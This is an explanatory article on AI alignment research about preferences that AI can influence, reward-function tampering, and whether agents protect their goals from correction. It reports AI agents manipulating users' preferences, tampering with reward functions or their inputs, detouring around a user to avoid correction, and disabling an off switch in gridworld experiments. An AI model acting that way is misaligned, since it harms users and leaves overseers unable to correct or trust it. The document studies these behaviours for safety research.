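# Judging Future Outcomes by a Person's Current Preferences, and the Problem of Freezing Them

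## The problem of judging by preferences that an AI can change

A current-preference objective scores an AI system's plans by judging every future outcome according to the preferences a person has when the AI makes the plan. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people want, have studied it as a way to remove a motive for manipulation. An AI scored by a person's future preferences can raise its score by making those preferences easier to satisfy. Scoring by current preferences removes that direct gain, but it can also give the AI a reason to keep the person from learning or changing their mind. This side effect is called preference freezing, or "reward lock-in" in the literature.

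Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, start from an everyday case. Alice has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her live more healthily. She tells it to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard what she said and order fast food. The assistant has to choose between the instruction Alice gave for exactly this situation and the request she is making now.

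The case gets harder if the assistant helped cause the change. Suppose its developers trained it to maximise Alice's future satisfaction, and in training it learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than nagging her about vegetables. It soothes her, she goes back to eating badly, and she is content. The later Alice endorses everything the assistant did, even though it would have horrified the earlier Alice.

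*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) examines people whose moral judgements shift from one session to the next, and considers whether to go by their latest preferences, some earlier ones, or a combination of the two. In two groups of participants, the later answers became more regular and drew on fewer features of each case. Those people may have stopped weighing all the information, which would favour their earlier answers, or they may have arrived at well-formed preferences, in which case the later answers should count. Alice's case is harder still, because the assistant's own conduct influences the preferences she will use to judge the outcome. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) makes the general point that a standard based only on satisfying expressed preferences cannot distinguish systems that respect people's agency from systems that win compliance by shaping what people want.

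### A notation for preferences that move

The usual mathematical model of an AI that acts over time is the Markov decision process. At each step $t$ the world is in some state $s_t$, the AI takes an action $a_t$, and the world moves to a new state $s_{t+1}$. A reward function $R$ gives each step a number. A policy $\pi$ is a rule that picks an action in every situation. The planning horizon $H$ is the number of steps over which the AI adds up the rewards. The AI looks for the policy with the highest expected total.

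This model has only one $R$, and it never changes. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) finds the same assumption in current alignment practice. Either developers adopt a particular set of values as a static target, or a personalised assistant takes the preferences it currently infers for its user as the target.

Carroll and colleagues drop the assumption by adding a second variable, $\theta$, for the state of the person. We can call it the "preference state", though it covers anything that affects how the person evaluates things, including beliefs and emotions. Each $\theta$ has its own reward function, and $R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$ is the number a person in that state would give to a step. The model represents influence by letting the AI's action help determine the next preference state as well as the next state of the world.

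A person in one preference state can also evaluate steps that will happen while they are in another. For example, a sober person can have firm views on what a friend should do with the car keys later in the evening, after the person has been drinking. Every step therefore has as many evaluations as there are preference states, and the AI's designer must choose which to add up.

In practice, the numbers would come from whatever technique developers use to learn a person's preferences from behaviour or feedback. Such techniques also pick up things other than preferences. For example, they may infer from a weak chess player's moves that he is trying to lose. A change in $R_\theta$ may therefore reflect a new belief or a passing mood. Carroll and colleagues accept this because they doubt that anyone will find a reliable way to separate preferences from these other factors.

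### Scoring each moment by the preferences of that moment

One natural choice is to let the person judge each step as they are at that step. This is the real-time objective:

$$U_{RT} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

The subscript $\theta_t$ means that each step is judged by the person's preference state at that step. This is appealing because the person at step $t$ is the one who lives through it. Recommender systems that use reinforcement learning already come close to this objective, because they add up engagement over time, such as clicks, and each click comes from the user as he or she is at that moment.

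Carroll and colleagues use the case of Bob to show what can go wrong. At each step, an AI system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories or do nothing. Exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing for a step turns him back. When he is not a conspiracy theorist, Bob assigns a value of 10 to inaction and −100 to exposure. When he is one, he assigns 100 to exposure and −100 to inaction. In either state, he applies his current values to every step, including those at which he would be in the other state. No policy is best under both sets of values, a situation Carroll and colleagues call normative ambiguity.

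Under the real-time objective the first exposure scores −100, because Bob is still unconverted when it happens. Every exposure after that scores 100.

| Planning horizon (steps) | Total for doing nothing throughout | Total for exposure throughout |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 4 | 40 | 200 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

Over $H$ steps inaction earns $10H$ and constant exposure earns $100H - 200$. Exposure is ahead once $H$ exceeds 200/90, or about 2.2, so steering Bob pays from the third step on. Mixed plans do not help. Each step of waiting before the first exposure forfeits 90 points, and a pause afterwards costs 100 points at once and another 100 to convert him again. (An appendix table in the paper lists Bob's case among those where influence is optimal at every horizon. By the paper's own numbers that is a slip.)

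Changing the figures does not solve the problem. If unconverted Bob hated the idea ten times as much and gave exposure −1,000, the only effect would be to lengthen the horizon the AI needs from three steps to 13. His aversion could also grow in proportion to the horizon, so that steering him is never worthwhile. Carroll and colleagues reply that converted Bob could then raise his own numbers, and the two would keep raising them without end.

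A defender of the real-time objective can accept the arithmetic and conclude that conversion is best for Bob, since he will spend nearly all of his time content. That conclusion depends on the contested assumptions that the value of a stretch of life is the sum of the values of its moments, and that 100 points from converted Bob measure the same thing as 100 points from unconverted Bob.

Another example in the paper is a harder case for this defence, because both versions of the person would rather the AI did nothing. In the first preference state, the person gives inaction 5 and influence 0. In the second, they give inaction 25 and influence 20. Influence puts the person into the second state, and inaction brings back the first. Over three steps starting in the first state, inaction earns 15, while influencing twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. The AI therefore influences the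 person against the wishes of both versions, because the person gives higher numbers in the second state. Someone who takes the numbers to measure well-being may still accept that result, but it is much harder to accept for anyone who takes them as a record of what the person wants the AI to do.

But some steering looks benign. Carroll and colleagues reuse Bob's exact numbers for Diana, who is tired and scrolling on the couch. She does not want her AI personal trainer to nudge her into a workout. Once she has energy, she is glad of the nudges and would want them even for times when she is tired. Many people would side with the energetic Diana, or at least hesitate. Her case feels different from Bob's, but we can't explain the difference mathematically because the numbers are the same. Under the real-time objective, the AI changes both of them because their scores are higher afterwards.

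These cases are invented, and the experimental evidence is narrower. In an October 2024 talk, *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, Carroll described further training a safety-trained language model to get a thumbs-up from users. Approval scores rose, and in very rare cases targeted manipulation and deception emerged. In one of his examples, the AI's memory recorded that the user was addicted to methamphetamine. Training for approval can evidently produce manipulation. But a thumbs-up records only the user's approval at one moment, so we cannot tell from it whether the user's preferences changed or the model merely pandered to the ones they already had.

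### What counts as an incentive to influence

People's preferences change without any help from AI, so a definition of influence needs a baseline. Carroll and colleagues use the case in which the AI does nothing. Let $\pi_{noop}$ be the policy of never acting. Under that policy the person's preference states $\theta_0, \theta_1, \ldots, \theta_{H-1}$ follow some course, or some spread of possible courses with a probability for each. This is the natural evolution of preferences. A policy $\pi$ influences the person if it leads to a different distribution over those courses:

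$$P(\theta_0, \ldots, \theta_{H-1} \mid \pi) \neq P(\theta_0, \ldots, \theta_{H-1} \mid \pi_{noop})$$

An objective has an influence incentive if every optimal policy under it influences the person in this sense. If even one optimal policy lets the person's preferences evolve naturally, there is no incentive, because the AI loses nothing by choosing that policy. With a horizon of one or two steps, the best policy for Bob is inaction, so there is no incentive. With three or more steps, every optimal policy begins by converting him.

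The definition of an influence incentive does not depend on what the AI is aiming at. An objective that rewards an AI purely for acting at random would have an influence incentive if random actions happened to change people. Earlier work by Tom Everitt and colleagues counted only cases in which control over the preferences is a means to a higher score. Carroll and colleagues chose the broader version because an accidental change can do as much harm as a deliberate one. Their definition also does not judge whether the influence is welcome, so a good maths tutor who leaves a pupil fond of algebra has influenced the pupil.

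Its weakness is the baseline, because it is hard to say what counts as inaction for a news feed. In an example about clickbait, Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as the inactive option, and they concede that this choice is somewhat arbitrary.

### Why long horizons favour steering

The result in Bob's case depends on the AI taking a loss once and then gaining at every later step. Carroll and colleagues prove that the same thing happens across a class of cases in which the world has finitely many states, nothing happens by chance, and the person has two possible preference states. The person starts in the first state, moves to the second only if the AI takes a particular influencing action, and can't return.

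The theorem uses the average score per step that the AI can sustain over an unlimited future for each preference state. It compares the average the AI can reach after changing the person's preferences with the best average it can reach without ever changing them. If the first is higher by some fixed margin $\epsilon$, however small, the real-time objective has an influence incentive at every sufficiently long horizon.

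Intuitively, the loss from reaching the point of influence, and from the displeasure the influence causes at the time, is fixed. The advantage afterwards grows with the number of steps, roughly as $\epsilon H$, so with enough steps it exceeds the loss, however large the loss and however small $\epsilon$.

The theorem does not strictly apply to Bob, because inaction reverses his conversion. If his conversion were permanent, the theorem would apply, with a long-run average of 100 against 10. The totals in the table would stay the same, because neither plan there ever reverses a conversion. The theorem gives only a sufficient condition. It does not apply where changed preferences are no easier to satisfy in the long run, and it does not specify how long "sufficiently long" is.

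Shortening an AI's planning horizon prevents some kinds of influence but not others. An AI that looks two steps ahead has no reason to convert Bob. But clickbait wins a click now and loses the user's trust later, so a system that looks one step ahead will serve it to anyone who still trusts the system. YouTube explored longer horizons in its recommendations partly to avoid clickbait. A longer horizon may, however, make other strategies possible, such as building up a habit of compulsive viewing. Lengthening the horizon can also create an incentive to influence people and then remove it. In one of the paper's constructed examples, inaction earns 1 point per step, while influence loses 10 points at each of the first two steps and then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on downwards. Influence is the better plan only at horizons from 6 to 15 steps.

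If the choice of horizon cannot solve the problem, the alternative is to change the subscript in $\theta_t$, which moves with time. The proposed remedy is to judge every future step by the preferences the person has today. This idea is borrowed from agents that plan with their current reward function.

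## Scoring the future with the present reward function

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns which actions earn it the most reward. The reward usually comes from a computer program, and a capable agent may find a way to change that program. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of an agent that plays chess by submitting moves as text, such as "Knight F3". It receives a reward between 0 and 1 that depends on whether the move was legal and whether either side has just won. A bug in the interface lets the agent submit, instead of a move, a command that makes its utility function (here much the same as a reward function) always return 1. From then on the agent gets the top score at every step, however badly it plays, and only has to prevent anyone from restoring the old function.

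*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) defines reward-function tampering in terms of the conditions the designers relied on. A reward function leads to the intended task only under certain conditions, such as the agent leaving the source code alone and not interfering with the feedback that trains the function. An agent tampers with the reward function if it influences the function by making one of those conditions fail. The definition therefore depends on people's intentions, so someone who saw only the states, actions and rewards could not tell tampering from an unusual way of doing the task.

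Some cases are at least partly real. A bug in some versions of Super Mario lets a player run arbitrary code by making particular moves in the game, and a capable agent could use it to set its own score. In 1950s experiments, rats with an electrode in the brain's pleasure centre kept pressing the button that stimulated it and forgot to eat and sleep. The case closest to Bob's is a hypothesis, also cited by Everitt and colleagues, that social media algorithms influence their users' emotions to get more likes. If that is true, and the algorithms' task is to serve useful content, they already tamper with their reward process, because the user is part of it.

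### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt and colleagues study the problem in a gridworld, a small board on which an agent moves one square at a time. The board holds rocks and a diamond, which the agent can push by walking into them, and a goal area to push them into. The designers want diamonds in the goal area and no rocks. Two numbers, one for diamonds and one for rocks, determine the reward at each step:

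$$R_t = \Theta_{diamond,t} \cdot (\text{diamonds in goal area}) + \Theta_{rock,t} \cdot (\text{rocks in goal area})$$

Each number is either +1 or −1 and has its own square on the board. When the agent stands on that square, the number flips. Another square represents the user. If the agent visits it, the user sets the numbers to what the designers intended, +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. At the start the numbers are reversed, so the program rewards rocks. The designers are counting on the agent to visit the user and stay off the two number squares.

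The table gives the reward per step in a simplified version with one rock and one diamond, depending on what the goal area contains.

| In the goal area | Initial numbers (rock +1, diamond −1) | After the user's correction (rock −1, diamond +1) | After tampering (both +1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock only | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Diamond only | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 2 |

A standard agent adds up the rewards it will actually receive, each set by the column in force at the time. It can get at most 1 per step in the first two columns, but it can get 2 in the last. One visit to the diamond square moves it to the last column, so if it has enough steps left to make up for the detour, its best plan is to flip the number and then collect everything. Everitt and colleagues reach the same result for the full board, where an optimal standard agent sets both numbers to +1 and gathers both rocks and diamonds.

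Starting with the right numbers would not remove the incentive to tamper. An agent that begins in the middle column can flip the rock number and reach the last column just as easily. The designers' initial mistake makes the example more realistic, but the incentive comes from how the agent adds up its score.

DeepMind has published code for this gridworld, but the 2021 paper reports no training runs. It works out what an agent would do if it planned perfectly, and describes experiments as an important next step.

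### The origins of the remedy

The idea of judging a new goal by the old one goes back at least to *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003). A Gödel machine is a design for a program that can rewrite any part of itself. Its initial code contains a problem solver, which interacts with the world, and a proof searcher, which looks for useful rewrites. The machine rewrites its code only after proving that doing so now gives higher utility than leaving the code as it is. Leaving the code alone keeps open the rewrites the searcher might find later, so the machine does not accept a small gain now if waiting would be better.

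The utility function is part of the code, so the machine can rewrite it too. But Schmidhuber allows this only if the new values are "provably better according to the *old* ones". A rewrite that made the function return the maximum for everything would pass this test only if it also led to more of what the old function measures.

How much protection this gives depends on the old function. In Schmidhuber's paper, the typical function is the expected sum of the reward signals the machine will receive from its environment. A machine with that function has no reason to redefine utility as 1, but it may have good reason to take control of the source of the signals. Schmidhuber describes a similar case, in which the machine would get the most reward by endlessly repeating one action that activates a pleasure centre, and might then delete most of its software, including the proof searcher. He calls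 environments where this happens uninteresting.

Everitt and colleagues think Schmidhuber may have been the first to encounter reward-function tampering. They describe his solution as using the current reward function to evaluate simulated futures. A Gödel machine relies on proofs rather than simulations, but it also evaluates futures with the current reward function.

Several papers addressed this question in 2011. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) reports Daniel Dewey's argument that reinforcement learning agents will alter their environments to get reward whether or not they achieve what their designers wanted. Dewey proposed giving the agent a pool of possible utility functions, each with a probability that depends on what has happened so far. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring studied agents that can replace their own program at every step and choose the one with the highest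 expected value.

Hibbard himself proved that, under certain conditions, an agent will not change its utility function. In his model a policy $\pi$ looks at the history $h$ and returns both an action $a'$ and the policy $\pi'$ to use next. The value of a policy is

$$v(\pi, h) = u(h) + \gamma\, v(\pi', ha')$$

where $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later utility count for less. The agent can change its policy as often as it likes, but the same $u$ scores every step.

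The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that after some history the agent could do strictly better by switching to another policy. Then on at least one continuation, the other policy would have to choose a better combination of action and successor than the original policy. But the original policy by definition chooses the best combination available after every history, so no switch is a strict improvement. Hibbard assumes that the agent changes policy only for a strict improvement, that $\gamma$ stays constant, and that nothing in the environment can read or write the agent's program.

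This argument depends heavily on the requirement of a strict improvement. In 2016, Everitt and colleagues pointed out that Hibbard had shown only that one of the best policies leaves the agent unchanged. Other policies might change the agent and still be equally good by its calculation. Everitt and colleagues compared agents that differ in how they calculate, and let each agent break ties in any way.

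One of their agents judges each step by the utility function that will be in force after that step. They proved that its best policy is to install a function that always returns 1. Its total is then $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 10 if $\gamma$ is 0.9. Playing chess well can't earn a higher total, because no step can score more than 1.

Another of their agents judges every step by its current function and correctly predicts how it will act after a change. They proved that this agent keeps choosing actions that are optimal by its original function, whatever modifications it makes, though the guarantee covers only situations it actually reaches. If the chess agent worked like this, it would not change its function. The new function would give every move a score of 1, so the agent would play worse and get a lower total by its current function.

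Judging by the current reward function is not enough to produce this result. An agent that does so but overlooks how changing the function would affect its later actions sees neither gain nor loss in the change, so it might make it by accident. Such an agent will not protect its present goal against correction, while one that considers the effect on its later actions will. Researchers call the first kind of agent TI-ignoring and the second TI-considering, where TI stands for time inconsistency.

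### The change of objective

In 2021, Everitt and colleagues generalized the remedy and named it current-RF optimization, where RF stands for reward function. They write $S_t$ for the state of the world at step $t$ and $\Theta_t$ for the parameters of the reward function that the program uses at that step. In the gridworld, $\Theta_t$ is the pair of numbers. $\Theta_t$ plays the same role for a program as $\theta_t$ does for a person in the real-time objective.

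Suppose that the agent makes its plan at step $k$ and that the last step is $m$. A standard agent maximises the expected value of

$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t; \Theta_t)$$

A current-reward-function agent maximises the expected value of

$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t; \Theta_k)$$

The only difference is the subscript on $\Theta$. To see what it does, suppose that the agent replaces the later parameters $\Theta_t$ with $\Theta'_t$ and that the states stay as they would have been. The gain to each agent is

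$$\text{standard: } \sum_{t=k+1}^{m} \left[ R(S_t; \Theta'_t) - R(S_t; \Theta_t) \right]$$

$$\text{current-reward-function: } \sum_{t=k+1}^{m} \left[ R(S_t; \Theta_k) - R(S_t; \Theta_k) \right] = 0$$

The standard agent's gain can be large, but the current-reward-function agent's gain is always zero because its score doesn't include the later parameters. Changing those parameters can matter to this agent only if it also changes the states, which the agent scores with $\Theta_k$ like any others. The agent can't tamper with $\Theta_k$ itself, because $\Theta_k$ is already set when the agent chooses its action at step $k$.

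In the simplified gridworld, a current-reward-function agent that plans at the start uses the first column of the table for the whole future. If it changed the diamond's reward from −1 to +1 and pushed both objects into the goal area, the altered program would give it 2 per step. But it scores this plan at 0 per step, because it still counts the rock as +1 and the diamond as −1. Putting only the rock there scores 1, so the agent no longer has a reason to tamper, though it now pursues rocks.

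"Current" refers to the moment of planning, and the agent plans again at every step. If the user corrects the numbers at step 5, the agent's plans use the corrected numbers from that step or soon after. The agent may therefore spend several steps pushing rocks into the goal area and later push them out to make room for diamonds. An agent built to keep its first reward function forever would never do this, because a correction would not change its plans.

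A standard agent that plans ahead can use a model that predicts the rewards it will receive. If the model is accurate, it will predict high rewards after tampering. A current-reward-function agent instead needs a model that predicts states, and it must be able to run its present reward function on the predicted states. This is easy when the function is a program that accepts any input, but harder when the agent can only get a score by acting and waiting for someone to respond.

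### Reading the result off a diagram

Everitt and colleagues use causal influence diagrams to check arguments of this kind. These diagrams show which parts of a decision problem can affect which others. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for the quantities it is trying to maximise, and circles for everything else. A solid arrow means one thing can influence another. A dotted arrow into a square shows what the agent knows when it makes that decision.

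The diagrams help to find an agent's instrumental goals, the things it has reason to bring about because they lead to more reward. An agent has an instrumental goal to influence something only if it is able to and doing so can increase its reward. On the diagram, that thing has to lie on a path of arrows from one of the agent's decisions to one of its rewards.

For a standard agent choosing its first action $A_1$, there are at least two such paths to the next reward:

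$$A_1 \rightarrow S_2 \rightarrow R_2 \qquad\qquad A_1 \rightarrow \Theta_2 \rightarrow R_2$$

In the path on the left, the agent earns reward by changing the world, as the designers want, and in the path on the right, by changing the function that scores the world. The current-reward-function agent's formula replaces the arrow from $\Theta_2$ to $R_2$ with one from $\Theta_1$ to $R_2$. Because $\Theta_1$ comes before $A_1$, no arrow leads from $A_1$ to $\Theta_1$, so only the left path remains.

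A longer path through $\Theta_2$ may survive:

$$A_1 \rightarrow \Theta_2 \rightarrow A_2 \rightarrow S_3 \rightarrow R_3$$

Here the changed reward function affects the agent's next action, and that action affects the world, which the agent scores with its present reward function. This path appears in the diagram of a TI-considering agent but not in that of a TI-ignoring one.

The diagrams can rule out an incentive to influence $\Theta_2$, but they can't prove that one exists. If no path runs from a decision through $\Theta_2$ to a reward, the agent has no instrumental goal to influence $\Theta_2$, however capable it is, provided the diagram leaves out no arrow that exists in reality. If there is a path, the agent may still have no such goal, because an arrow shows only that one thing *can* depend on another. For example, a standard agent whose reward function already gives every state the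 maximum reward has nothing to gain by tampering, even though its diagram contains the path.

### Three assumptions

Everitt and colleagues state three assumptions about which arrows are missing. If any of these assumptions is false, the agent may again have a reason to change its reward function, even though it judges everything by the present one.

The reward function has to be private to the agent, so that it affects the world only through what the agent does. This fails if others can read it. Suppose a second agent inspects the first agent's source code and cooperates only with programs inclined to cooperate. The first agent may then rewrite its reward function to win that cooperation, because cooperation leads to states that its current function scores highly. Hibbard's condition that nothing in the environment can read the agent's program already excluded such cases. This assumption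 of privacy is hard to defend when the reward function describes a person, because what people want affects what they do.

The reward function also has to carry no information about how the world will develop beyond what the agent can learn from the current state and its own action. Suppose the user knows where more diamonds lie, and this knowledge shows in how the user resets the reward function after a change. A TI-considering agent that wants diamonds then has a reason to tamper with its function. It would gain nothing from the altered scores themselves, but the user's reaction could help it find diamonds. A TI-ignoring agent doesn't have this reason to tamper, because it plans as if it will never observe its later reward functions.

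The last assumption is that the reward function scores only states, so the number that the present function gives to step $t$ must not depend on which reward function is in force at step $t$. Suppose designers want a system that keeps doing well by its own standards, and they write a function that gives one point for every step at which the reward program then in use outputs a score above 0.9. The agent applies this function to the whole future, as the remedy requires. But the function uses the later programs' outputs, so the score depends on $\Theta_t$ again, and the agent can earn a point per step by making those programs output 1.

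A reward function could take later reward functions into account and penalise changes to them. In 2016, Everitt and colleagues argued that this was unnecessary, because their agent avoids harmful changes without any penalty. A penalty could also prevent useful self-modifications, such as one that makes the agent compute faster but otherwise barely changes its behaviour, and it may be hard to write a rule that allows these and forbids the rest.

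In the 2021 paper, Everitt and colleagues concede that the assumptions may not fully hold in many settings, and they recommend judging case by case how far each one fails and what follows. The result is therefore much weaker than a general guarantee, but it gives designers specific things to check. Designers worried about tampering can use the privacy assumption, for instance, to ask who can see the reward function and what those observers would do differently if it changed.

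### Fooling the function and getting the goal wrong

An agent can leave its reward function unchanged and still feed it false information, which Everitt and colleagues call RF-input tampering. In one of their hypothetical examples, a self-driving car discovers a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to be at its destination, so it stops driving. Its reward function is intact and would give the right score if it had the right position. The chess agent could similarly alter the chessboard program to show wins that never happened. The theorem about judging by current utility does not rule out this kind of tampering.

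Ring and Orseau illustrated the problem with a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent rewrite its observations before it receives them. Hibbard proposed a remedy based on his own experience. When he can't see or hear his dogs, he believes that they are resting in the kitchen, and he cares about how they really are. He evaluates his mental model of the dogs, and he suggested that an AI's utility function should likewise score the agent's learned model of the world instead of its raw observations.

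Hibbard worked through two small examples. In the second, the agent scores 1 whenever its previous action matches the present value of a variable that it observes directly. Watching the variable lets it predict the value correctly on three steps out of four, and it guesses on the other, so it averages $0.75 + 0.25 \times 0.5 = 0.875$. If it keeps the delusion box on, it can no longer follow the variable and its average falls to 0.5, so it leaves the box off. He notes that examples are not a general proof. The agent also has less reason to leave the box off when the world is predictable, because once it has an accurate model of a deterministic world, it no longer needs to observe anything.

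Everitt and colleagues combine this idea with current-RF optimization. The resulting agent scores its predicted beliefs about the world with its current reward function. This deals with both kinds of tampering if the reward function can interpret the agent's beliefs correctly and the agent's observations sometimes reveal whether it has done the task.

None of these changes improves the reward function. The gridworld agent that stops tampering still pushes rocks until someone corrects its reward function. Everitt and colleagues leave open the problem of specifying a good one. If the current reward function is wrong, it matters a great deal whether the agent will let someone correct it.

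## When an agent protects its present goal

A current-reward-function agent replans at every step, so a change to its reward function can make it undo its earlier work, as when the gridworld agent gathers rocks in the goal area and later pushes them out. Everitt and colleagues call this behaviour time-inconsistent. It scores badly under both reward functions, since the rocks should have stayed in the goal area under the original function and should never have been there under the corrected one.

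An agent that plans several steps ahead can deal with this in one of two ways. A TI-considering agent takes into account that its later actions will follow its later reward function. A TI-ignoring agent plans as if its present function would govern everything it does. Both score the future with the present parameters $\Theta_k$, so they agree on which states are good, but they predict different states. If $\pi_\Theta$ is the policy an agent follows when its parameters are $\Theta$, the two agents predict the state $S_t$ from different sequences of policies:

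$$\text{TI-considering: } \pi_{\Theta_k}, \pi_{\Theta_{k+1}}, \ldots, \pi_{\Theta_{t-1}}$$

$$\text{TI-ignoring: } \pi_{\Theta_k}, \pi_{\Theta_k}, \ldots, \pi_{\Theta_k}$$

The TI-considering agent has the more accurate picture of its own future, and this gives it a reason to protect its reward function.

### Omohundro's argument

The argument that agents will protect their goals is older than this terminology. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) considers a system that can change its own description of its goals. A mistaken change could be disastrous by the system's current goals, because its later actions might not achieve them. The system therefore has reason to study any change very carefully before making it.

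*AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a talk on the paper, gives the example of an agent that loves books. A mutation, or a suggestion from an arsonist, gives it the goal of burning them, and from then on it works against its original goal. The loss is large because a change of goal affects every later action, whereas an ordinary mistake affects only one or a few.

Omohundro expects almost every sufficiently powerful system to preserve its utility function. He allows three exceptions, which all arise because the function is physically stored. If an agent's utility is the length of time its stored function reads zero, it does best by overwriting the function. An agent short of memory may delete parts of a large function that it expects never to use. And an agent in a conflict may make itself want revenge even when revenge would harm it, and let its opponent see this, because a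 credible threat deters attack. The assumptions Everitt and colleagues later stated exclude all three cases. In the first, the function scores its own stored parameters, and in the other two it affects the world directly, by taking up memory or by being visible to an opponent.

Everitt and colleagues point out that the argument also assumes the agent takes time inconsistency into account when it plans. Omohundro assumes that the system can model the effects of its actions, but a system could predict the rest of the world very well and still plan as if its later actions would follow its present goal. Whether an agent protects its goal therefore depends on both how capable it is and how its designers built it to plan.

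An agent with a reason to preserve its goal may also fail to do so. *The alignment stability problem*, a forum post about AI systems that keep learning after deployment, accepts that a very intelligent agent that chooses actions by their consequences will resist changes to its goals. But a system that has to balance many goals may come to understand them differently as it learns, without deciding to change them.

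### The path through the next action

The formal version of Omohundro's argument is the longer path in the influence diagram, $A_1 \rightarrow \Theta_2 \rightarrow A_2 \rightarrow S_3 \rightarrow R_3$.

Everitt and colleagues model a TI-considering agent as a series of agents, one per step, each with its own reward function. Today's agent chooses $A_1$, which can affect tomorrow's parameters $\Theta_2$. Tomorrow's agent chooses $A_2$ to score well under $\Theta_2$, which helps determine the state $S_3$. Today's agent then scores $S_3$ by its own parameters, $\Theta_1$. It gets the best score if tomorrow's agent shares its goal, and the simplest way to arrange that is to keep $\Theta_2$ equal to $\Theta_1$.

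Given the three assumptions about missing arrows, Everitt and colleagues conclude that a TI-considering agent's only possible instrumental goal for its reward function is to preserve it. They use "preserve" loosely, since the function can change as long as every policy that is best under the later function is also among the best under the present one. For example, an agent that gains 1 point for a rock and loses 1 for a diamond has no reason to resist an update that raises the reward for a rock to 2, because its behaviour would stay the same.

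For a TI-ignoring agent, the path's second arrow is missing. The agent plans as if it would still use $\Theta_1$ to choose $A_2$, so $\Theta_2$ has no effect on $A_2$ in its plan. The plan also uses $\Theta_1$ to determine the score, so $\Theta_2$ doesn't affect that either. The agent therefore gains nothing by changing or protecting $\Theta_2$. This conclusion needs only two of the assumptions, that the function is private and that it scores only states.

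Everitt and colleagues take the idea from Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong, who in 2016 designed agents that people could safely interrupt. Their algorithms optimise a hypothetical objective that leaves out the effect of interruptions on later behaviour. In his talk, Omohundro dismissed attempts to stop AI systems from modifying themselves, because a capable system would treat any barrier as a problem to work around. A TI-ignoring agent needs no such barrier, because its plan gives it no reason to prevent changes to its goal.

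### What the two agents do in the gridworld

Visiting the user's square would correct the agent's reversed numbers. The square lies on the direct route from the agent's starting point to the objects, so the agent has to take a detour to avoid the user.

Suppose there is one rock and one diamond, and the agent plans 20 steps ahead. If it goes straight through the user's square, it can have either object in the goal area for the last 14 steps. The detour takes two more steps, which leaves 12.

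| | Through the user's square | Around the user |
|---|---|---|
| Total the TI-considering agent predicts | −14 | 12 |
| Total the TI-ignoring agent predicts | 14 | 12 |
| Actual total by the numbers the designers intended | 14 | −12 |

The TI-considering agent predicts that after visiting the user it will gather the diamond, which its present function scores at −1 per step, so it takes the detour and gathers the rock. If it had no way around the user, it would score higher by standing still for all 20 steps, for a total of 0, than by letting the user correct it.

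The TI-ignoring agent predicts that it will gather the rock whichever way it goes, so it takes the shorter route. The user then corrects the numbers, and the agent plans again and gathers the diamond, as the designers intended. This good result depends on the agent's wrong prediction about its own behaviour. It also depends on the user's square being on the agent's route, because the agent was not looking for correction and would have had no reason to make a detour for it.

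In the full gridworld, Everitt and colleagues find the same difference between the agents. An optimal TI-considering agent avoids the user and the squares that flip the numbers, and gathers rocks. An optimal TI-ignoring agent does not avoid the user, leaves the numbers alone, and gathers diamonds.

The TI-considering agent's caution would be useful if its initial reward function were correct. It would avoid squares that could corrupt the function, whereas a TI-ignoring agent would cross one if it lay on the shortest route. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the choice between the agents depends on whether it is more important to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it. Letting the user change it looks better in the gridworld because the initial function is wrong and the user is right. If the function were correct and the user were careless or malicious, the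 TI-considering agent would do better.

A TI-ignoring agent is simpler to program in one respect, because it doesn't have to predict how a new reward function would change its behaviour. But it also can't prepare for that change. While it is still rewarded for rocks, it has no reason to keep the diamond within reach, even if the user is about to make diamonds the goal. Everitt and colleagues note that an agent that plans for several possible future reward functions may be more careful about such side effects.

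### Which learning algorithms lead to which behaviour

The learning algorithm can determine which kind of agent designers get, even if they didn't choose it. In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) studied what happens when something overrides an agent's chosen action, such as a supervisor interrupting the agent or damage making its movements unreliable. Their experiments do not change the agent's reward function, but a new reward function matters to a planning agent because it changes the agent's later actions, and an override changes them too.

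Many learning algorithms keep an estimate $Q(s, a)$ of the total reward expected after taking action $a$ in state $s$. After each step, the algorithm moves this estimate towards the reward $r$ it just received plus the discounted value of what comes next, $r + \gamma\, Q(s', a')$, where $s'$ is the new state. The algorithms differ in which next action $a'$ they use.

Q-learning uses the action with the highest estimate, whether or not the agent will get to take it. Sarsa uses the action that its policy leads to, which is ambiguous when a supervisor can step in, so Langlois and Everitt separate two versions. Virtual Sarsa draws $a'$ from the agent's own policy, as if nobody would interfere, and Empirical Sarsa uses the action that actually happens. They also tested an evolution strategy, which tries out whole policies and favours those that collect the most reward, without estimating the value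 of single actions.

They ran all four on two small gridworlds. In one, a supervisor may stop the agent on its way to a goal unless the agent first disables an off switch. In the other, a bottle of whisky is in the agent's path. Drinking it earns a small reward, but afterwards the agent often moves at random, which makes the goal harder to reach.

| Algorithm | Next action used in learning | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
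|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | The one with the highest estimate | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | One drawn from the agent's policy | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | The one that actually happens | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | None, it compares whole policies | Yes | No |

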